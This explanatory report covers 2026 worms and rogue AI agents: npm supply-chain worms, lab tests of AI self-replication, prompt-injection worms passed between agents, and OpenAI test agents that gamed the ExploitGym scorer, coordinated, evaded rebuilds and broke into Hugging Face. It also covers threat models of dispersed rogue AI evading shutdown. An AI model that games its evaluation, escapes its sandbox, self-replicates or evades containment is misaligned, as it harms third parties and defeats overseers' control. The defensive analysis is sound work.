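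In October 2026 a variant of Shai-Hulud made it dangerous to cancel a stolen token. It had infected version 0.5.144 of the package tensorlake, which npm then withdrew. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the variant kept checking whether the GitHub token it had stolen still worked, and deleted the user's files if it did not. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) also warned that cancelling the token could destroy files. The usual advice is to cancel stolen tokens first and then clean the computer. Here the victim had to disable the malware first, while the attacker could still use the token.

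GitHub faces a harder choice than an individual victim. It can cancel thousands of stolen tokens at once, but it cannot first disable the malware on its customers' computers. Cancelling the tokens could therefore set off the damage, as blocking WannaCry's domain did.

Central control also works only if the operator notices the infection. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the releases had got past the registry's malware scans. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes how such worms went from novel to routine within the year.

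### ChainDrop

The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 spread like Shai-Hulud and used a command channel like GlassWorm's. A Russian report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher package count. The attack began with keyv, a package with 154 million weekly downloads. The attackers had broken into the automated system that prepared keyv's releases, so they could publish through npm's official route for trusted publishers. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) adds up the normal monthly installs of all the affected packages, which shows how far the worm could have reached but not how many computers it infected.

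ChainDrop read its commands from Ethereum, another public blockchain, so GitHub could not block them. But the worm needed npm to spread, and GitHub could delete releases and revoke publishing rights there. Machines already infected could still read commands from Ethereum after the last malicious package was removed. When defenders shut off one service that a worm depends on, it often still has another, which they can shut off only if somebody controls it.

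## Self-spreading AI in laboratory tests: what defenders could shut off

The worms described so far carried a fixed set of methods for getting into other computers. In 2026 researchers built experimental worms that use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to work out a method for each computer they find. Unlike Conficker and WannaCry, these worms need a running AI model. If a company runs the model, it can cut off the worm's access, but if the worm runs the model on computers it has broken into, there may be no company that can do this.

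### Where the model runs

A language model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that software uses to calculate a reply to text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands and reading the results. Large models need a lot of memory and usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet with a key that identifies their account. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) explains that the biggest models, some thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

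Malware that relies on a hosted AI model has to contact the hosting company each time it uses the model. The company can close the malware's account without knowing who is behind it, much as a registry can suspend a domain, and every copy using that account then stops getting answers. But the company first has to pick out the malicious requests from many ordinary ones. The attacker can also open another account, switch to another company or use keys stolen from victims. The October 2026 variant of Shai-Hulud stole credentials for AI services, and cancelling a stolen key also interrupts the victim's own work.

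Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot switch off the copies. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a worm could carry the weights from machine to machine or download them again from a public site. A worm can also consist only of text that passes between other people's agents and uses whatever models those agents already have.

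| How the worm uses a model | What every copy needs | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends requests to a hosted model | a working account or key | the host |
| Downloads an open-weight model | a site that offers the file | that site, though others may have the file |
| Carries an open-weight model | computing power on hacked machines | the owners of those machines |
| Passes as text between agents | a channel that agents read | the channel's operator |

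### Palisade's copying tests

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks an AI would need to master to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and extracting a model's weights. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat but could already do many of these tasks and were improving rapidly.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a test of the whole self-replication sequence. An agent had to break into another computer, install the necessary software, copy a model's weights there and start a working copy that could repeat the process. Palisade had planted a weakness in a web application on each target but, according to The Decoder, did not tell the agents what the weaknesses were.

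| Model | Who controls it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 33% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion parameters) | anyone who downloads it | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 (122 billion parameters) | anyone who downloads it | 6 to 19% |

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their makers' servers, so agents using them installed an open-weight model on the target instead. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the first agent, but not the copies it had already made. To stop the spread, the company hosting the model has to act before the first successful copy, whereas domain registries could still cut Conficker off from its author after it had infected millions of machines.

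In a separate run, Qwen 3.6 copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, at about 50 minutes per step. Palisade warned that this would be a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut such an agent down. A court order or police seizure in one country would leave the copies in the other three running.

The test conditions favoured the agents. Live in the Future notes that a competent administrator would have patched the web applications, and that the target machines had GPUs capable of running a model. Palisade also told the agents to replicate and let them run commands without human approval. Its simulator's worst case assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines and no defence. Under those assumptions, the agents made 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes.

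Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that such an agent could spread unnoticed, because moving its large weights would look suspicious. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen 3.6 takes up 54 gigabytes, and an ordinary office might well notice a transfer of that size. Companies that work with AI are less likely to notice, because they routinely move such files. They also own the GPUs the worm needs.

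One expert considered the rate of improvement the most important finding. Within a year, Anthropic's models went from 6 to 81 percent and OpenAI's from 0 to 33 percent. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 did better than Qwen 3.5 with less than a quarter of the parameters, so it can also run on less powerful machines.

### A worm on stolen graphics processors

Palisade tested agents against one target at a time. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* on a worm that spread through a whole network. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and it did not need any commercial AI service. By contrast, the researchers note, a hosted Claude model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operations in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed.

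The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) to imitate a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Some had publicly disclosed software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits. Others had weaknesses such as default passwords or badly configured services. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. It had to find them, work out how to get in, gain administrator rights and install a copy of itself, which then did the same.

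The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4. In two of the runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. (The paper describes 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 is 70 percent of 33. The higher figure is its share of the 31.3 weaknesses.)

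Only 44 percent of the individual attempts to break in succeeded. Most of the failures came from faulty code, after the model had correctly chosen what to attack. The worm made up for this by having different copies try the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be:

1 − 0.56^4 ≈ 0.90

The chances were not really independent, because some machines resisted attack all week. But the calculation shows why a worm can spread even if its model fails more often than it succeeds.

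The worm could also use flaws that were absent from its model's training data. The researchers added three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public descriptions of those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would find even more unpatched computers than WannaCry did.

The experiment left out much of what would slow a worm in a real company. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection software. The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding, so that criminals could not use their work. The results show that a fairly small model can plan and carry out varied attacks, but not how far it would get among mostly well-protected machines or how soon somebody would notice it.

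The worm was slow even in these conditions, taking a week to reach about 20 machines, whereas NotPetya brought down a bank's network in 45 seconds. A model has to reason through each attack, which gives defenders time they did not have in 2017.

### Whether the worm has a single point of control

Guan and colleagues argue that defenders could not stop the worm by removing any one part. Copies on machines without a GPU send their requests to copies on machines with one, and if a GPU machine goes offline, they send them elsewhere. The researchers write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would leave the worm running, and that the remaining copies could reinfect cleaned machines.

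The worm's copies need to reach at least one machine with a GPU to use a model. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the test network represented computers with GPUs. An administrator who disconnected those five and blocked traffic to the outside would leave the copies on the other 28 without a model. Blocking outside traffic would be necessary because the researchers assumed that the worm had already taken over GPU machines elsewhere and could use them at first.

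A company can therefore shut off the worm's reasoning on its own network, much as it can block GlassWorm's access to Solana. But nobody can do this for every company at once, the way Hutchins did with WannaCry's domain. Each network's administrators would have to know about the infection and act.

In the main runs, every copy of the worm sent its questions to a model on one shared pool of GPUs, which the researchers could have switched off. They shared the pool because they had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several test networks at once. They tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on a newly infected GPU machine, and it succeeded in about 69 percent of 32 attempts. Spreading and setting up a model each worked, but the week-long runs did not test them together. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

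The network of copies may also have weaknesses. Gameover Zeus had no central server either, but defenders cut it off by getting infected machines to connect to machines they controlled. If copies of an AI worm accept answers from any machine that claims to have a GPU, defenders might use their own machines to send useless answers. The researchers withheld many details of their design, so it is unclear whether this would work on their worm. A criminal could also add signature checks to block it.

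A kill switch in an AI worm's code would be less reliable than WannaCry's was. Guan and colleagues saw the worm rewrite its own program several times after an attack failed, although they had not asked it to improve itself. An AI worm might remove a check like WannaCry's while trying to fix something else, and defenders could then stop only some of the copies. The researchers therefore put their safety controls outside the infected machines, where the worm could not change them.

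### Small models on home devices

A worm that needs GPUs can use only a small share of the world's computers. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published a study of whether a worm could instead run on cheap household devices. These devices are plentiful and often insecure, and no company controls which programs run on all of them.

Researchers first tested whether a small model could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware, and one with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types. They also split Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model.

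Gemma produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on the boxes, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. Each box held a different piece of the model, so unplugging one would presumably have stopped the model until another box took over that piece.

In another test, Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. It had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. They did better at the setup task when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first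 generation to as much as 84 percent in later generations.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits of Anthropic's test. The imitation devices had an open connection with no login, so the worm did not have to break in. Anthropic therefore treats its result as an upper bound. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small for it. Whoever controlled that server could have switched it off and stopped the worm. The worm that Anthropic warns about would have no such server, but the eight-machine test did not produce such a worm.

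Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed", objecting that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents and that the researchers had told them to spread. This is a good objection if the worry is that an AI system might start spreading by itself, because the test was not designed to find out whether one would. It matters less for a worm that somebody releases on purpose, since that person would also start the program and tell it to spread.

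Kurtzer's point about the missing login is harder to answer. Palisade and Guan's team both tested break-ins, but they used models running on powerful GPUs. None of the three experiments showed a small model breaking into a cheap device and then running there well enough to attack the next one.

Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 at copying by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate. Palisade's results from May suggest the gap was already narrow. Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, completed the whole sequence, including breaking in, in a third of its attempts. But it was copying itself to ordinary servers with GPUs, which are easier to set up than a TV box. Even if the forecast is right about ability, a model that takes most of an hour to write a page would still need faster devices or a lot of time.

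The researchers expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months. Defenders would have weeks to respond if somebody noticed the worm while it had infected only a few devices.

### Worms made of text

Some worms need neither a software flaw nor a GPU. Many people now run agents that read messages, save notes and act on a schedule. An agent receives instructions and other material as the same kind of text, so it can end up following instructions in a stranger's message. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed how such a message can spread through three open-source agent programs. The paper did not name the programs because their makers were still fixing them.

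The attacker only has to post a message containing an instruction where an agent will read it, such as a shared channel on Slack or Discord. The agent saves the text, or a summary of it, in one of its files. It later rereads the file as part of its routine, follows the instruction and posts a similar message. Another agent reads that message, and the process repeats without anyone clicking anything. The text passed between different agent programs in a chain of three steps, and the researchers designed it to keep working after agents had summarised or reworded it.

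Zha and Wang found 31 places in the three programs where saved text could return to the model. In 26 of them, the model received the text as though the user had just typed it, and agents were more likely to obey text placed there than text in their background instructions. Ordinary permission limits did not stop the worm, because each agent used only permissions its owner had given it.

Every copy of this kind of worm depends on the platform it spreads through. The operator of a messaging service can delete the message or close the channel without knowing who first posted it. That stops the spread through that channel but leaves the text in the agents' files, and an agent connected to a second service may post it there. The makers of an agent program can change how it handles saved text, but the programs in this study run on users' own machines, so each user has to install the update.

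Zha and Wang propose such a change. They describe the attack as three events that have to happen in order:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W(f) means that the agent writes text influenced by an outsider to a file f, R(f) means that the model later reads that file, and A is a risky action such as sending a message or changing a setting. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". Preventing any one of these three steps breaks the chain. The defence labels text from outside, keeps the model from reading it back as trusted material, and limits what an agent may do after reading something from outside.

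The researchers prove that no text from an attacker can complete the chain if the program enforces these rules. The proof assumes that the labels survive every summary and copy, and one unlabelled file could let the text back in. The defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary tasks still worked. Some users may still find it restrictive, since people often want an agent so that it can read outside messages and act on them.

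### Slowing the spread

A worm dies out if each infection leads, on average, to less than one new infection, so defenders do not have to block every attempt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies this to networks with different kinds of agent. Suppose an infected email agent infects an average of 0.6 other email agents and 0.5 coding agents, and an infected coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email agents. The worm would die out among either kind alone, but in a network with both, each infection leads to 1.1 new ones, so the worm can keep spreading.

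In Matsuoka's example, the combined figure is 1.092, so 100 infected agents would lead to about 240 in the tenth round. Isolating agents from one another and restricting what they can save reduces the figure to 0.381. The same 100 agents would then lead to 38 new infections in the first round, about 15 in the second, and about 6 in the third. Matsuoka chose the starting numbers for illustration, so the example does not measure how well these controls would work in practice.

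Guan and colleagues recommend similar measures against their worm, including segmentation, which means dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs. This would prevent an infected laptop from attacking every server in the building or sending questions to the building's GPUs. Segmentation works whichever flaw the worm uses, so it is useful against a worm that changes its methods. Stolen passwords could weaken this defense, because copies of the worm shared every password they found, and some might work across the divisions.

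Patching helps less against Guan's worm than it did against WannaCry, which a single patch could keep out. Guan's worm broke into machines with faults such as bad configuration about as often as machines with published flaws, and a software company cannot patch a customer's default password. The researchers suggest adapting the worm to find such weaknesses so that owners can fix them before an attack. That would speed up the search but not necessarily the repairs, which many owners put off even during the Conficker outbreak.

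Detection is the least tested of the three measures because the researchers ran no detection software. Their worm should have been easy to notice, since more than half of its break-in attempts failed and its models kept the stolen GPUs busy. A criminal would try to make it harder to detect. Detection is most useful when the worm sets up a model on its first GPU machine in the network, because the copies on weaker machines depend on that machine.

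Defenders can use any of these measures without knowing who released the worm, but each requires someone to look after the network. A company can assign staff to do this and disconnect infected machines at the same time, so that they do not reinfect the cleaned ones. Few households have anyone who would notice that a TV box had become slow. Internet providers could warn them, but the Conficker cleanup took years, and a worm that doubled every few days on home devices would spread much faster than a similar cleanup could remove it.

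## Stopping rogue AI agents of unknown origin: the Hugging Face break-in and published proposals

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. Unlike the laboratory worms, which researchers had told to spread, these agents had not been told to break in. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July but did not learn whose they were until a week later.

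The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on isolated computers, without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same internal package store, and they found they could leave messages for one another there.

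About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI let into its offices to investigate, concluded that the agents mainly hoped to find out how the scoring worked.

### From the break-in to the culprit

| Date (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
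|---|---|---|
| 8 July | | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package store |
| 11 July | Agents obtain credentials, then run commands on the company's servers | |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to several systems | Many of the agents stop at about 01:30 |
| 13 July | The company shuts out the remaining agents | Agents take control of the package store |
| 16 July | The company announces the break-in | |
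| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is safe |
| 19 July | | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies discover the connection | The two companies discover the connection |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 does not give the time of detection. It describes agents moving through the company's systems "over a weekend" (11 and 12 July) and a response earlier in the week it was published. The company promised that serious alerts would reach staff within minutes on any day, so it may have been slow to respond that weekend.

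Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspected that some outside process had ended them, but could not establish the cause. Hugging Face therefore faced a much weaker attack on 13 July than on 11 July. Its measures worked against the remaining agents, but nobody knows whether they would have worked against all 700.

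The two companies were in contact for about three days before either saw the connection. (In a talk summarised in Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI dated its first message to 16 July, a day earlier than in its report.) Some clues had already reached Hugging Face's systems. METR found that they had rejected some agents as bots for connecting from an OpenAI server. The name of OpenAI's package server also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, though neither METR nor OpenAI reports when the staff noticed it.

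Stolen credentials showed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had stolen them.

Luck played a part in this. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert on 19 July, an incident OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the break-in. Without that attack, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

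### What Hugging Face did alone

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers, cancelled the stolen credentials and tightened its rules on which programs could run. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents had taken over a Modal customer's rented environment and were using it as a base. The agents lost access to that environment too. None of these steps required knowing who the attacker was.

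In the agents' records, METR found that one agent told the others a Hugging Face credential no longer worked, while another mistook the errors for signs of a busy server and decided to wait.

Hugging Face said the attacker's control channel moved by itself between public services. OpenAI later found that the hijacked servers had collected orders every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face could close that channel on its own, but the agents also passed data through text-sharing and web-screenshot sites, which have many legitimate users.

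AI helped detect the break-in and reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face first tried commercial hosted models for the reconstruction, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours instead of days. A company that hosts models could similarly mistake a victim for the attacker when looking for a malicious account to close, because a victim's questions about an attack can look much like the attacker's.

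### What needed OpenAI

The measures at Hugging Face protected its own systems, but the agents were running on OpenAI's servers and could continue elsewhere. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, about five and a half hours after the alert.

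Responders then disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models that drove the attack and had locked away the weights. Six days later it found another version still in use, which it had missed despite having full access to its own computers, and shut that down too.

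OpenAI's technical report mentions no theft of the models' weights, so the company could stop the agents by shutting down its own servers. If the agents had copied the weights to Modal or Hugging Face, shutting down OpenAI's servers might not have stopped them.

OpenAI also had the logs, whereas Hugging Face could see only what had reached its own systems. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the logs showed the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI could therefore warn those services. It also reported the flaws in the package store to its maker, JFrog, so that other users could get a fix.

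But for weeks OpenAI could have stopped the tests and did not. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package store. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

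Identifying the source also changed how Hugging Face saw the attack. The company had reported a crime by an unknown attacker. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, now said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### METR's 2024 threat model

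A rogue AI acts and sustains itself outside the control of any person responsible for it. The July agents acted without permission, but OpenAI was paying for the computers they ran on. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, describes the harder case, in which AI agents have their own weights and earn the money they need to keep running.

In this scenario, the agents make money, for example through email fraud, and spend it on computing power for more copies. If sellers check customers' identities, the agents could buy through shell companies or use ordinary gaming chips. They then spread across many small groups of computers and conceal who operates them. Police who find one group learn little about the others, and the remaining agents can replace what was lost. After consulting specialists, METR's researchers thought competent agents could probably keep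 most of these groups hidden.

The argument assumes that the agents are "competent". They have to make each purchase without attracting attention, and one careless payment could link several groups. Human criminals make such mistakes, and agents that share a model might all make the same one.

In 2024 it was also doubtful whether an AI could copy itself to another computer. Agents have since done so in laboratory tests, and the July attack showed that hundreds of them could cooperate for days against a real company, sharing discoveries, dividing up the work and taking over from one another. Both developments make the early steps of the scenario much more plausible.

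The later steps remain untested. The July agents did not have to buy computers or hide from the police. They did try to disguise their actions, but in the records METR examined, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and they often described the plan openly in their reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. An AI would have to disguise its actions much better to survive for months.

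### RAND's last resorts

If dispersed copies did survive and threatened all of humanity, governments might consider measures that affect every computer at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assesses three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

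| Option | Intended effect | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power supply that the AI needs | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Severe disruption of essential services |
| AI programs released against the rogue AI | They disable it or compete with it for computers | They may escape control or do unintended damage |

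A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre. A wire picks up a voltage in proportion to its length, so a piece one centimetre long would receive:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

That can destroy small electronic parts. But a building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field to a tenth, which leaves 50 volts, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks no one can predict the real damage without setting off such a pulse.

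The pulse is also strong over only a limited area, about 100,000 square kilometres for each explosion. The earth has some 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it, the United States would need:

(0.10 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

It would have to space them out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse might also hurt people more than the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or could restore itself from backups, people would have destroyed the power and communications they needed to fight it.

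A government could try to shut down the internet by interfering with traffic routing, disrupting the domain name system or disconnecting cables and other equipment. Vermeer expects this to be very difficult in practice and doubts that the shutdown would be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Copies of the agent would also keep running on the computers they had already reached, as Conficker did after defenders blocked its domains. Defenders would have to coordinate their response without the internet, whereas the registries that blocked Conficker left every other domain working.

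The third option is more selective. Vermeer discusses "hunter/killer" AI, which would seek out the rogue system, and "digital vermin", which would crowd it out of the computers it uses. Both are speculative. In a 2026 essay, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, argued against fighting AI with AI. Hugging Face's experience supports a modest version of the idea, since an AI model helped its staff read the logs, but that model worked on the company's own computers and took no action on anyone else's. A hunter program would have to enter strangers' computers, as the FBI did with PlugX. The command that removed PlugX always did the same thing, whereas the operators of a hunter program could not test in advance everything it might do.

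Vermeer concludes that none of the three last resorts is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or dividing up a network, which are much closer to what defenders have done against worms.

### Would the older methods still work?

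Every copy of an AI needs a network connection, somebody to pay the bills and a computer to run on, usually a powerful one. Hosting companies, internet providers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges control most of these things. They can close an account for fraud or hacking whether the customer is a criminal or a program. The July agents relied on a package store, a rented cloud environment and other people's accounts, all of which the owners could close.

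Copies of a rogue AI are difficult to stop because they do not all need the same computer. Conficker's copies all computed the same lists of domain names, so the registries knew what to block. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are spread evenly over 50 hosting companies, and 45 of the companies find and close every account running a copy. The other five do nothing, so 100 copies survive. If the number of copies doubles every three days, there will be 1,000 again in ten days.

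The defenders could still win by repeating the sweep every week. Each sweep leaves a tenth of the copies, and the survivors multiply about fivefold before the next:

0.1 × 2^(7/3) ≈ 0.5

The number of copies would halve every week, even though no sweep would catch them all, as long as the survivors kept spreading to all 50 companies. If they noticed which five companies do nothing and stayed there, later sweeps would find no copies, and the number would grow fivefold every week. The defenders would then have to persuade those five companies to act or get other networks to cut them off.

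An AI might well notice an attempt to stop it. Conficker's author responded to the blocking with a new version within four days, and AI agents can respond faster. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store on 6 July, it closed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and limited the kinds of requests they could send to the store. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed later that day. The first of the later test runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's warning about "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced".

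This is a serious problem for any defence that relies on predicting the next move. Like GlassWorm's operators, an AI could wait until it needed a new meeting place before choosing one, so defenders would have no list to block in advance.

An AI can also read about the defences it will face, but what it reads may mislead it. The July agents had studied the paper that describes ExploitGym. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers. The paper had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they obtained the codes, so they did not simply submit them. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it and broke into another company partly for that purpose.

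The agents' reliance on one another may have been another weakness. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that came from a single coordinator. Defenders who controlled a message board that agents used might be able to give them useless tasks, though neither METR nor OpenAI reports that anyone tried this.

Closing accounts, cancelling credentials and isolating machines should therefore still work against an AI, whatever its code looks like, because these steps remove something it is using. But they protect only one company or network at a time, unless all copies of the AI depend on one company's servers.

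### Finding the developer

If the copies run on their developer's servers, finding the developer matters more than any other step. It matters less once the weights have escaped, because the developer can no longer switch the copies off. The developer can still tell defenders what kind of hardware the model needs, search its logs for signs of what the agents were trying to do, and run its own copy to test ways of detecting the others. Identifying an open-weight model helps least, since anyone could have downloaded and started it.

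Governments would want to know the source for a different reason. A government that mistook a runaway test for an enemy attack might retaliate against an uninvolved country. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised an American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell who had started the attack on it, or whether the attacker was using a hosted or an open-weight model.

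A victim could look for a rogue agent's developer without having a suspect. On 13 July Hugging Face knew which credentials its attacker had stolen. It could have sent every large AI company a way to recognise them, such as a hash of each, and asked the companies to search their systems. OpenAI eventually made the connection by matching credentials, so such a search might have revealed it several days earlier, while OpenAI's agents were still running. This would depend on companies being willing to search and to admit what they found.
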